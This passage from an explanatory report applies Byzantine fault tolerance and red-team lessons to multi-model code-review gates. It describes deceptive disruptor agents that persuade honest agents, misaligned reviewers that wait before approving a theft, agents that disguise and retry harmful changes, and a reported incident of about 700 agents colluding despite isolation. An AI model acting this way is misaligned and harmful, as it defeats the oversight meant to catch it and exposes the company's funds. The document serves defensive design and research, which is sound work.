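Groups did much worse at keeping out bad content when the disruptor had something specific to spread. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents running GPT-4.1 discussed news stories. One agent received false evidence, and the others received true but incomplete evidence. The false information appeared in 58.9 percent of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4 percent of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions. GPT-4.1 recognised all the falsehoods when it had the whole article. Reviewers who each read one part of a patch and rely on each other's summaries would be in a similar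 position to the honest agents.

The 41.6 percent figure doesn't apply to language models in general. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, ran a similar game with GPT-4o. Groups agreed 95 percent of the time without a disruptor, 86 percent with one prompted to disrupt and 83 percent with one trained to disrupt. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, found that five of six other models agreed more than 92 percent of the time without a disruptor. Both games ended automatically once the honest agents held the same number, whatever it was, so the agents didn't have to notice that they agreed and vote to stop.

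### Trimming extreme proposals

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether ordinary code could fix this kind of failure. They used 15 honest agents and a growing number of disruptors, all running a small Llama model. By the 3f+1 rule, a suitable algorithm could tolerate seven disruptors, but the models often failed to reach agreement even with far fewer disruptors.

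The researchers then gave each honest agent a filter that removes the f lowest and f highest numbers the agent has received, where f is the number of disruptors the design tolerates. With no more than f disruptors, at most f numbers can lie above the range of the honest proposals and at most f below it, so every number that remains is within that range. Agreement rose to about 100 percent. In 30 games with four disruptors, at three settings of the model's randomness, the groups agreed 8 times without the filter and 29 times with it. The filter also worked when the researchers set f too high, which matters because a company would rarely know the true number of disruptors.

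These disruptors were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the ends of the range and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer disruptor could propose numbers within the range of honest members' proposals. Ju and colleagues tried a similar filter in another number game, where groups without a disruptor reached agreement 46 percent of the time. The filter fully restored agreement against a prompted disruptor, raising it from 32 to 47 percent, but raised it only from 14 to 23 percent against a trained one.

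Trimming also requires answers that can be put in order, and "accept" and "reject" have no extremes to remove. The nearest equivalent is to ignore the answer with the least support, but if only one reviewer noticed the stolen cents, this would discard its answer.

### Scoring the answers

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) separates the agents that write answers from the agents that judge them. Each evaluator scores every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores by their geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 82 and 85 and two colluding evaluators give it 0, the average is 49 but the median is 80. The method needs an honest majority of evaluators.

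On 100 exam questions, the system chose 71 correct answers. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a two-thirds vote on one leader's proposal and 50 for a simple majority vote. They didn't run those votes, but assumed that each would accept an answer from a fixed position in the ranking, about a third or halfway down. The comparison therefore shows that picking the top-ranked answer is better than picking a middling one, and provides little evidence about resistance to disruptors.

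They tested resistance on one example question with eight honest evaluators. The system withstood six colluders but failed with seven, even though honest evaluators were still a majority of the fifteen. This is probably because the honest evaluators' scores differ and pull the geometric median in slightly different directions, while the colluders' identical scores all pull it toward the same point. Based on the published totals, an ordinary median of the evaluators' overall scores would still have ranked a correct answer first, by 66 to 39.

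The bad answers in this test contained inserted advertisements or altered numbers, which made them easy to mark down. A plausible mistake was much harder to spot. One honest agent's wrong answer scored 83.0, compared with 88.2 for the best correct answer. A disruptor that submitted a similarly plausible wrong answer would need very little help from colluding evaluators.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) give more weight to agents that report higher confidence. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour reports higher confidence than its own. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. They report that this works even if six of seven agents are "Byzantine", far beyond the classical limit of one third.

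But these six agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, not to deceive. Each task had ten questions, chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong. The agents also reported their confidence honestly. But if four agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.9 and one liar gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0, the method picks the liar's answer. Another version of the method reads confidence from a model's internal activity, which is harder to fake. It did better in the tests, but it requires access to the internals of every member.

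**Scores computed by the receiver.** In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores the answers it receives, so a liar does not control the score that others use for its answer. The agent also scores its own answer in the same way. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and then revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any reliable agent may have, counting honest but weak agents as unreliable.

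The method also restricts which agents hear each other. For any two non-overlapping subgroups, at least one must contain an agent with F+1 or more neighbours outside its own subgroup. This ensures that discarding F messages can't split the group into subgroups that no longer influence each other. With seven agents and F = 3, a fully connected network meets this requirement, because the smaller subgroup has at most three members, each of which hears at least four agents outside it.

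Lee and colleagues tested this on 100 mathematics problems with four strong agents, two weak ones and a disruptor that always claimed full confidence. After six rounds, the honest agents' majority answer was right on 78 to 79 percent of the problems, compared with 38 to 49 percent under confidence weighting. The result hardly depended on the network. The disruptor was crude, though, since it only repeated a weak model's answers to unrelated questions.

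Ju and colleagues tested adapted versions of these defences against a trained disruptor. Three honest agents and the disruptor debated 400 exam questions. The figures are the share of the honest agents' final answers that were correct.

| Defence | No disruptor | One trained disruptor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| Ignore the dissenting answer with the least support | 68% | 46% |
| Ignore agents less confident than oneself | 68% | 32% |
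| Score the answers oneself and drop the worst | 68% | 37% |
| Train the honest agents to resist persuasion | 71% | 69% |

One of the three honest agents was instructed to follow others readily, which makes the group look weaker than it needs to be. But even if that agent had been wrong every time, the other two agents' accuracy must have fallen from about 69 to 38 percent. The training in the last row worked well and also protected against a disruptor from earlier research. Nobody retrained the disruptor against the hardened agents, so we don't know how long the protection would last.

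Restricting which agents could communicate had a clearer effect in the number game. Agreement among five honest agents fell from 24 to 2 percent when the disruptor was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but stayed above 80 percent when a stubborn honest agent was at the centre and the disruptor was on one arm.

### Agreement by conversation and by code

When reviewers answer separately and ordinary code counts their votes, a compromised reviewer controls only its own vote. If the reviewers talk to each other, it can also persuade honest reviewers to vote wrongly. The number of compromised reviewers, f, then understates how many votes may be wrong, and a design for f = 1 does not protect against the additional wrong votes.

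In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol worked on a set of competition mathematics problems alongside three disruptors. Before any discussion, all four honest agents had the right answer to every problem, so a majority vote of the seven members would have been right every time. After six rounds of discussion, the honest majority was right on 93.3 percent of the problems with receiver-side scoring, and on 10 percent with confidence weighting.

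Discussion may not add much even when every agent is honest. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models how each agent's belief in the correct answer changes as it reads the others' replies. In the basic model, the belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same from round to round. Most of the benefit of debate then comes from the final majority vote, and experiments broadly supported this. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), agents often revised their solutions after reading their peers' reasoning, so even unanimous agreement might be temporary.

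Discussion helps when some members know more than others, so a company that bans all discussion loses this benefit. In another test by Lee and colleagues, weak agents improved from about 43 percent to between 55 and 60 percent after hearing from strong ones.

Code can guarantee that a group follows a rule, but the rule itself can be wrong. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol that certifies a group's verdict with signatures from 2f+1 agents, and then found a way to subvert it. Suppose five honest agents judge the evidence for a claim insufficient and three judge that it supports the claim. Two disruptors join the three, which ties the vote at 5 to 5. The published tie-break favoured "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict. A four-line code change fixed this by requiring a margin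 of at least one vote.

Xu and colleagues also tried to filter out agents whose written reasons differed too much from the group's. This failed because honest agents' reasons differed more from each other than from the planted agents' reasons. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest agents about twentyfold, which supports asking reviewers for short answers in a fixed format.

The payment company should therefore have each reviewer record its vote before seeing the others' votes, and let the gate count them. Reviewers could still exchange evidence afterwards if the gate lets them change an approval to a rejection but not the reverse. A compromised reviewer could then persuade others to delay a sound patch but not to release a harmful one.

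### What prompted disruptors leave out

Most of the disruptors in these experiments were ordinary models instructed to cause trouble, so the results probably understate the damage a capable adversary could do. In the exam debates of Ju and colleagues, a disruptor that had only been prompted lowered the honest agents' accuracy from 69 to 61 percent. After training, the same model lowered it to 32 percent, and to 25 percent when it also had help choosing the most persuasive of several draft messages. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) placed one deceptive model in a layered group whose last member combines the others' answers. Larger deceptive models did more damage, and a single strong one could erase the group's entire advantage over its last member working alone.

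The disruptors also misbehaved from the first round of every game, which gave the filters something to detect. A misaligned reviewer could vote honestly on a thousand page layouts and then approve a theft. Jo and Park suggest using past evaluations to decide who stays in the group, but such a reviewer would have an excellent record. None of the experiments tested a group with a member that waits before misbehaving. None involved code review or real money, and the number games have no harmful outcome that a disruptor might want.

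Finally, the experimenters chose the number of disruptors, usually one, and made the other members honest. In Anand and Pappas's games, honest and disruptive agents ran on the same weights and differed only in their instructions. This is a fair model of an attack in which a planted document takes over one instance. But if the weights themselves were misaligned, all the copies could share the disruptive aim. Trimming extreme values and taking a majority vote would then fail, because both methods rely on most members being honest.

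## Attack exercises and records of deployed systems

The disruptors in the language-model experiments were mostly ordinary models instructed to cause trouble. Intrusion-tolerant servers have faced better opponents, because their designers have invited attacks from red teams, which are groups of professional attackers who work with the owner's permission.

### The DARPA exercises

One early target was APOD, a set of defences BBN Technologies developed for DARPA between 1999 and 2003. APOD responded to attacks by, for example, moving replicas to other machines, blocking suspicious addresses and changing network ports. The red team's task was to make an image server unavailable. *Adapt, Automate or Perish* (Pal, 2018) reports that without APOD the server became unavailable immediately. With APOD, most single attacks failed, and the team had to combine several. Successful runs took about 45 minutes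 on average, and the fastest took about 10. The defences added 5 to 20 percent to the server's response time.

APOD therefore mainly delayed attackers, which helps only if the defenders use the time. A 45-minute delay gives an administrator time to disconnect a machine, but ten minutes may pass before anyone reads the alert.

In 2002 DARPA set a harder test, challenging researchers to make an existing information system survive "unconstrained attack by a nation state-level red team", according to Rubel, Atighetchi and colleagues (2008) in *Effective Monitoring of a Survivable Distributed Networked Information System*. BBN's design, called DPASA (Designing Protection and Adaptation into a Survivability Architecture), beat a rival from Boeing. Sanders (2007), in *Probabilistic Validation of Computer System Security*, reports that the project cost 11 million dollars and took about 25 people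 two and a half years.

The system passed weather reports, target data and flight plans between the programs that military planners use. DPASA split its core into four groups of machines with different operating systems. Each group had an outer "crumple zone" of proxies to absorb attacks, an operations zone that did the work, and an executive zone for management.

The system had to keep all its critical functions running while under attack by a top-grade red team that had spent three months planning. For 12 hours, it also had to stop 95 percent of attacks from succeeding.

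The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Joint Battlespace Infosphere (JBI) Demonstration/Validation Exercise* (2006) describes the test. One red team came from a private company, Cyber Defense Agency, and a second from the National Security Agency and Sandia National Laboratories. Military staff worked through a 72-hour air operation compressed into 12 hours. Referees checked whether each message between the programs arrived within its time window, and they marked in advance the messages whose loss would make the mission fail. DARPA had first planned to record only whether the mission failed, but it switched to counting messages because a single pass-or-fail result gives little information.

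The laboratory first ran a baseline exercise on a relatively unprotected version. The attackers connected directly to an internal network, which simulated an insider and saved them time getting past a firewall. But they were not allowed to attack the network that ran the main air-planning software, because its vulnerabilities were already well known. A real enemy would probably have started there, so the attack was not quite "unconstrained".

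The laboratory's account gives the scoring method but no scores. Pal calls DPASA a high-water mark in the design of survivable systems and says it showed the need for more automation, but he helped design it, and his assessment can't replace the missing scores. BBN's next project tried to automate the defenders' reasoning. In controlled red-team tests, the automated reasoner's decisions came close to the right ones, but Pal says that building a usable model of the system for it was extremely hard.

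Even if the system had earned full scores, DARPA would not have known how secure it was. Sanders, who led the validation work, points out that red teams find problems but provide too small a sample to measure security. A system with only a 50 percent chance of surviving each exercise has a one in eight chance of surviving three in a row.

His team therefore also worked backwards from seven things an attacker might want, such as blocking a message or reading a secret one. They broke these goals down into 114 steps and found 216 minimal combinations of steps that would achieve one of the goals, which showed the testers where to look. However, one assumption in the written argument for the design's security was that there were no insiders. A company that deploys a possibly misaligned model can't assume this, since the model is an insider.

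### Spire and the power grid

Spire is a control system for power grids, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the company Spread Concepts. In such systems, a central server called the master collects readings from equipment, displays them to operators and sends out commands, for example to open a circuit breaker. Spire runs several masters, which agree on every step using a 3f+1 protocol, and a special compiler gives each one a different memory layout.

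*Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes an April 2017 trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in which a red team from Sandia attacked two systems installed side by side. One was a commercial product set up according to NIST's recommended practices. The other was Spire with four masters, enough to tolerate one compromised master but too few for scheduled recovery, which the designers left out. Spire's designers had a week to set it up, and could then watch the attack but not respond to it.

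| Where the attackers started | Commercial system | Spire |
|---|---|---|
| Office network, outside the firewall | Took over a breaker controller within a few hours | Could not see the system after a couple of hours |
| Control network | Also blocked correct updates to the operators' screen and sent false ones | Two days of attacks without effect |
| Inside one master, with the source code | Not part of the trial | Attacks on the third day without effect |

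Most of the first two days tested ordinary prevention. The team scanned for open ports, impersonated other machines and flooded the network with traffic. Babay and colleagues credit Spire's survival mainly to encryption and a careful network set-up. Each machine accepted traffic only from listed addresses, the switch had a fixed record of which machine was on which port, and a plain cable connected the breaker controller to the proxy that protected it. They think the attackers could otherwise probably have shut down the system without attacking the replication protocol.

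The exercise first tested replication on the third day, when the designers gave the team an ordinary user account on one of the four masters. The team shut down that master's communication software, but the other three kept working. It then tried two known exploits to gain full control of the machine, but the operating system was recent enough to include fixes for both flaws. The designers then gave the team full control of the machine and the latest source code. The team studied the code in its own laboratory but still found no way to disrupt the system in the time it had.

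In one attempt, the team used a real flaw it had found in the communication software, which every master ran. It inserted an exploit into its own master's copy, and the other masters accepted that copy as a legitimate member. The attack failed because the flaw was in a part of the program that is switched off in Spire's mode of operation. If that part had been running, the flaw might have affected all four masters at once, despite their different memory layouts.

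The trial stayed within the theorem's limit. The team was not given a second master, and with f = 1 the guarantee does not cover two compromised masters. The team also worked off-site, and Babay and colleagues suspect that with closer contact it would have attacked the protocol itself more once the simpler attacks had failed. They acknowledge that the team might have succeeded with more time.

The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of replication, because Spire's designers had hardened it for the exercise, while the commercial product had a standard configuration. A single well-hardened master might also have survived the first two days, but it could not have survived the third.

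In early 2018, Spire ran for six days at a Hawaiian Electric power plant that no longer generated power but still had a live connection to the grid. This time it had six masters, so it could tolerate one being compromised while another was recovering. It controlled three real breakers and a larger simulated network without interruption, and it updated the operators' screen faster than the plant's commercial system. Nobody attacked it, so the trial tested only whether the design was practical. A later version for substations withstood another attack by Sandia in 2022.

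Spire can also recover from some failures that exceed f. If too many masters crash and lose their data, the system can query the breakers and other equipment for their current state and use it to rebuild its own. An ordinary replicated database has no such outside source. The payment company has one for part of its data, the records of the banks that moved the money. Comparing its ledger with those records would reveal a diverted payment even if every reviewer had approved the code, but only after the money had left.

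### Flaws that operating systems share

The DPASA team used different operating systems to keep one flaw from defeating several replicas. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues checked how well this works using the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws. They counted the flaws shared by each of the 55 possible pairs of 11 operating systems over roughly 15 years, up to 2010.

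On a server with few extra programs, the most important flaws are those in the operating system itself that an attacker can exploit over a network. More than half of the pairs of operating systems shared at most one such flaw. Pairs from the same family, such as two versions of Windows, shared more of them than pairs from different families did. One of the best groups of four was Windows Server 2003, Solaris, Debian Linux and OpenBSD. By this measure, BASE's mixed file service could have used a better group, since two of its four operating systems, OpenBSD and FreeBSD, are closely related.

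These counts are more encouraging than the experiments with independently written programs, but they measure only how often one known flaw would defeat two replicas. An attacker can also use a different flaw for each. Suppose that, for each of four unrelated systems, there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker knows an unfixed flaw. Even if the systems share no flaws, there is about a 5 percent chance that the attacker can break into at least two. The database also contains only flaws that people have found and reported, and people search popular systems harder than obscure ones.

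In 2006, Obelheiro and colleagues pointed out that designers routinely assumed independent failure, but that few had examined whether anyone could achieve it in practice.

They suggest listing the parts of a system that could differ between replicas, which they call axes of diversity, and counting the choices available for each, which they call its degree. The axes include the operating system, application, database, location and administrators. Having different administrators helps because an intruder who can't break into a machine may still trick the person who runs it. Separate locations protect against fires and floods, and against smaller mishaps. One of the researchers saw a server lose its disk after a cockroach laid eggs on the controller. By the estimates they cite, writing a second version of the application costs about 70 to 80 percent as much as the first. Using different existing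 products costs much less.

If all the components are the same on one axis (a degree of one), that can cancel out their diversity on all the others. For example, sharing the same weights would undo the diversity of reviewers that run on four operating systems.

### Ethereum's client software

The blockchain network Ethereum is a large working example of replicas that run independently written software. Its replicas, called validators, have each locked up a deposit and vote on the state of a shared ledger. Several teams have written their own versions of the voting software, known as clients, from one public specification.

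Validators vote once in every epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. A block of transactions normally becomes final after about two epochs, once validators with at least two thirds of the total deposits have voted for it. (This is the same proportion as a quorum of 2f+1 out of 3f+1.) If too few validators vote, the network still adds new blocks, but none of them becomes final. The effect of a fault therefore depends on how many validators it affects:

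| Share of validators with the fault | The fault stops them from voting | The fault makes them vote for the same invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | Correct blocks still become final | Correct blocks still become final |
| Between one third and two thirds | Nothing becomes final | Nothing becomes final |
| More than two thirds | Nothing becomes final | The invalid block becomes final |

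The table assumes that every other validator votes correctly, and it covers only faults that make validators vote for one side. Validators that deliberately voted for both sides, as the two liars did in the group of four, could finalise two conflicting blocks with little more than a third of the deposits.

On 11 May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalising blocks for about 25 minutes, and the next day for a little over an hour. Two clients, Prysm and Teku, were overloaded because some validators were sending votes that referred to an old state of the ledger. Both clients rebuilt that state to check the votes, which used up their memory and processing time. Together they ran more than half of the validators, according to estimates at the time. Other clients, including Lighthouse, handled the same votes without stalling, so the network kept producing blocks and recovered. Finality lost liveness, as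 defined earlier, but kept safety, because no two conflicting blocks became final.

A similar fault affected Prysm alone on 4 December 2025, just after a network upgrade. Prysm again spent its resources rebuilding old states. Over 42 epochs, or about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks. But only about a fifth of the validators ran Prysm. Participation in voting fell to about 75 percent, roughly eight percentage points above the threshold, and blocks continued to become final.

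The fault that lasted much longer did less damage because fewer validators shared it. If it had affected Lighthouse, which by then ran about half of the validators, finality would have stopped. Four equal groups of reviewers, each from a different developer, have the same margin as the network had in December 2025, since losing one group leaves 75 percent. If one developer supplies half of the reviewers, the company is as exposed as the network was in May 2023.

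This is a rough natural experiment, because the software and the network had both changed in the meantime. The threshold is arithmetic and hardly needed testing, but nobody could have calculated beforehand which clients would fail together. In 2023, two teams working in different programming languages had made the same choice about old votes, much as students at two universities overlooked the same case in a geometry problem. Someone who listed fail-prone sets by client would have wrongly put Prysm and Teku in separate sets.

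Both faults were accidents that made validators fall behind or stop responding, and other validators could see this at once. A company with misaligned reviewers should worry about the bottom right cell of the table, where the faulty majority keeps voting on time and the vote looks normal.

### Several signatures and one web page

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large part of its funds in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. Each signer had their own complete key, and a program on the blockchain counted the signatures. This is simpler than a threshold signature but enforces the same kind of rule.

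On 21 February 2025, the signers approved an instruction that replaced the program controlling one of the exchange's wallets. The instruction looked like a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, took about 1.5 billion dollars.

The thieves altered the web page that all the signers used, without stealing any signing keys. Another company, Safe, ran the page, and the thieves had broken into the computer of one of its developers. The altered page displayed the transfer that the signers expected but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. The devices displayed the real transaction in a form that few people can read, so every signer relied on the page.

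Suppose each of three signers has a 5 percent chance of being deceived. If they check independently, all three are deceived about once in 8,000 times. If they all depend on one page and that page has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, all three are deceived one time in 20, and adding more signers does not reduce the risk. The keys had several holders, but they all relied on the same interface.

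The altered code acted only on Bybit's wallet, and the thieves removed it within minutes of the theft. Another customer who tested the page would have found nothing wrong. Random tests would also fail to catch a reviewer that misbehaves only on refund code.

For the payment company, whatever shows the reviewers a patch is the equivalent of the page. Each reviewer's machine should therefore fetch the files and compare the old and new code itself, preferably with different software, as well as computing its own hash. The human release manager also needs an independent view, probably more than the models do, because a person is less likely to read the raw file.

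### Copies of one model

InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents acted together in a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

If all 700 of those agents can act together, they form a single fail-prone set, and none of the voting rules gives any guarantee, however many more copies the designer adds. If the designer instead counted the agents as separate replicas, the usual formula would give a tolerance of 233 compromised members, since 700 = 3 × 233 + 1.

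One incident shows that copies of a model can act together, though not that they always do. That possibility is enough for a designer listing fail-prone sets, who should by default count all instances of one model as one replica, even if they run on separate machines. Isolating the instances is still worthwhile, because it may contain an attack that reaches one of them through a planted document. But isolation can't justify counting them separately when the concern is a fault in the weights.

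To guard against accidental slips, the company could have three instances of the same model read each patch and count their majority decision as that model's single vote. The gate would then need further votes from models outside that model's set.

### Working from incomplete records

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from cases like these. A theft of 1.5 billion dollars makes news everywhere, but the public usually hears nothing when a signer notices a strange transaction and refuses to approve it. The news also leaves out how many such wallets exist, and ten known thefts would be alarming among a hundred wallets but reassuring among a hundred thousand.

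The record also omits some failures. An intruder who copies data and leaves may never be noticed, and a misaligned model that is waiting for a better opportunity has done nothing to report. Published trial results may be biased too, because designers choose when to hold trials and whether to publish the results. It is therefore hard to tell whether the public record makes intrusion tolerance look better or worse than it is.

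Even a single failure can show which components can fail together, and one case is enough to put a group on the list of fail-prone sets. Signers who share an interface belong on the list after Bybit, and clients that handle old votes in the same way belong on it after May 2023. A successful defense is not enough to take a group off the list. For example, one day of failed attacks from inside a single Spire master is no reason to remove the communication software that all the masters share.

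Ethereum comes closest to having a complete record, because every vote is public. Between the failures of May 2023 and the Prysm fault of December 2025, the network completed about 210,000 epochs without losing finality. This supports an estimate of how often accidental faults interrupt finality, at least while the mix of clients stays similar.

The payment company can keep its own record of this kind. The gate should log every vote, including overruled objections, because voting normally hides the faults they reveal. The log won't show mistakes that every reviewer missed, so someone also has to recheck a random sample of the patches approved unanimously. If all 300 patches in a sample are sound, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the unanimously approved patches are bad. This result applies to honest mistakes in the kind of patch sampled, since a reviewer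 that behaves well until one particular patch arrives would pass the same check.

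## A worked deployment: AI agents that change production code

The payment company can combine the four techniques in one design. Coding agents propose changes to the live service. Five reviewers, each a model from a different developer, read every change in a fresh session and vote before seeing the others' votes. Each reviewer has a small signing program that holds one share of the release key, and the servers run a change only if enough reviewers have signed it. The coding agents work in short sessions with passwords that expire, and the release gate runs the tests and logs every vote.

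The company still has to decide how many of the five must approve. All failure rates, volumes and sums of money below are illustrative.

### What five reviewers let through

Suppose each reviewer misses a harmful change 5 percent of the time and wrongly rejects a good one 2 percent of the time. If three approvals are enough, a harmful change goes live whenever at least three reviewers miss it. If they miss changes independently, the probabilities are:

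| Reviewers who miss the change | Calculation | Probability (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² | 0.113% |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 | 0.003% |
| All five | 0.05⁵ | 0.00003% |
| At least three | Sum of the above | 0.12% |

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three reviewers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. With five reviewers, about 12 of every 10,000 harmful changes go live, compared with 500 when there is only one.

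Suppose that one percentage point of each reviewer's 5 percent miss rate comes from a cause that misleads all five at once, such as a way of hiding theft that no current model recognises. In the other 99 percent of cases, each reviewer misses the change with probability 0.04/0.99, or 4.04 percent, which keeps its overall miss rate at 5 percent. At least three of the five then miss it in 0.062 percent of those cases. The overall probability that at least three miss it is 1% + 99% × 0.062%, or about 1.06 percent, nine times the earlier figure.

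The shared cause lets through 1 percent of harmful changes however many reviewers there are, so even with nine reviewers and a five-vote majority, 1.001 percent would still go live. Requiring all five reviewers to approve would stop almost all the other harmful changes, but it would also block 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent, of good changes if false alarms are independent.

Requiring four approvals works better than either rule. In the table below, a compromised reviewer approves every harmful change and rejects every good one.

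| Illustrative results | Three of five | Four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes that go live, independent misses | 0.12% | 0.003% | 0.00003% |
| Harmful changes that go live, 1 point shared | 1.06% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| The same, with one reviewer compromised | 1.9% | 1.03% | 1.00% |
| Good changes blocked | 0.008% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, with one reviewer compromised | 0.2% | 7.8% | 100% |

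Mistakes by the gate add to these figures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as V + (1−V)P, where V is the failure rate of the voter, here the gate, and P is the rate at which the vote goes wrong. If the gate wrongly released 0.5 percent of harmful changes, the four-of-five figure would rise from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, and adding reviewers would not reduce the gate's own errors.

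They also had three models extract hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. On pages with several statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69, and the worst made 30 in 70. A majority vote of the three made one error. The vote protected against the two weaker models' errors but did not improve on the best model, though these runs covered only seven chemicals.

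### How realistic the rates are

In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve models judged 114 pairs of small hardware designs, with one correct and one faulty design in each pair. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5 percent of the faults, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct designs. This evidence suggests that the company's 5 percent rate for missed faults is pessimistic and its 2 percent rate for rejected good changes is optimistic. One of the more accurate models rejected 13 percent of correct designs. If five reviewers each rejected good changes at that rate, independently of one another, requiring all five to approve would block half of all good changes, and requiring four to approve would block 13 percent.

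Three of the weaker models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they traced the design's logic before giving a verdict, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Taking a majority vote of five answers from one model did not help, because all five agreed more than 90% of the time.

Security flaws appear much harder to catch. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 31 proposed changes that introduced a vulnerability or left one open. The commercial reviewer CodeRabbit let through 7, and the researchers' system, running a DeepSeek model, let through 9. Even if reviewers missed flaws independently, a miss rate of 25 percent would mean that a three-of-five rule released 10 percent of harmful changes and a four-of-five rule released 1.6 percent.

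CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the changes but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. An agent that fixes only the reported problem may therefore submit a new version that still has the vulnerability. A misaligned agent could also keep trying. If it disguises a theft in ten ways and each has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. So the gate should stop an agent after a few rejections and have a person look at what it was trying to do.

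The size of the shared part is even less certain. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples, and all five found nothing in 19 of them. But in Mahmud's test, all twelve models failed on only one of 228 designs, because the specification didn't match the supposedly correct design.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) estimates a common-cause fraction of about 0.46 from Kohli's panel of nine judges. IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, expects 0.005 to 0.05 for equipment of diverse design. If the company's reviewers were as correlated as Kohli's judges, the floor would be about 2.3 percent instead of 1 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that their estimate is an upper limit, because the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often the whole panel fails together. The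 estimate also comes from judges who compared sentences, so it may not apply to reviewers of code.

### Five compromises against four techniques

The table below assumes the four-of-five rule. "Masks" means the compromise can't cause a harmful release if the remaining reviewers judge correctly. "Limits" means the technique reduces the damage or the chance of it. The last column shows what splitting the key adds to the vote.

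| Compromise | Replication with voting | Diversity | Rejuvenation | Threshold keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Masks it in up to three reviewers, but all five may read it | Limits: one wording may not work on every model | Limits: ends the session, but the text remains | Untouched: misled reviewers sign validly |
| Poisoned memory | Masks it in up to three reviewers | Limits, if reviewers have separate memories | Limits, if the backup predates the poisoning | Untouched |
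| Stolen credential | Masks up to three reviewer logins, but not a gate login | Limits, if administrators differ | Limits: the credential expires | Masks a gate login or up to three key shares |
| One misaligned model | Masks | Limits: other models may lack the fault | Untouched, unless its scheme needs several sessions | Limits: it can't release code by taking over the gate |
| Misaligned trait shared by several models | Masks it in up to three reviewers | Limits: makes sharing less likely | Untouched, unless the scheme needs several sessions | Untouched |

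Masking gets weaker with each compromised reviewer, because fewer honest ones remain to catch harmful changes. As an illustration, if honest reviewers miss harmful changes independently, 0.05 percent of these changes go live with one compromised reviewer, 0.7 percent with two, 9.8 percent with three and all of them with four. The coding agents should run on a sixth developer's model, because a reviewer that shared a fault with them would approve their harmful changes.

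### What remains trusted

| Trusted part | What can happen if it fails | How to reduce the trust |
|---|---|---|
| The voter (the release gate) | It holds back releases or reports failed tests as passed | Replicate it, and have the servers check signatures |
| The log | Someone erases the evidence of a theft | Send a fingerprint of each entry to an outside party |
| The key holders' view of the change | All five sign a change they never saw | Each machine fetches the files and computes the hash itself |
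| The store of weights | Someone swaps a reviewer's weights, and every restart loads the replacement | Check the files against a hash kept elsewhere |
| The reviewers' instructions | One edit tells every reviewer to ignore the refund code | Keep them where the coding agents can't write |

The company can replicate the gate by storing the votes in an existing database that tolerates Byzantine faults. Laws and colleagues point out that a service's custom logic is harder to replicate, because developers can't adopt it ready-made. If a reviewer runs on its developer's servers, the company can't inspect the weights and has to trust the developer's store.

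Ghanem and Al-Bander grade a log by who could alter it unnoticed. The operator or the provider can rewrite ordinary provider logs. Signed entries with outside witnesses reveal later changes, and hardware that certifies which program wrote an entry also makes it harder to invent one. But even a perfectly protected log can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of web pages in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit of about 8 megabytes. A signature on such a reading would be valid but cover only the beginning of the page. The company's log should therefore record whether each reviewer received the whole change.

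Shared instructions are an easily overlooked common cause of failure among reviewers. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for a commercial review service, describes an optional file in the customer's code repository whose contents go to every reviewing agent as its highest-priority instructions. The file can list folders in which the agents should report nothing. If a company lets coding agents edit this file, a single change can affect all the reviewing agents.

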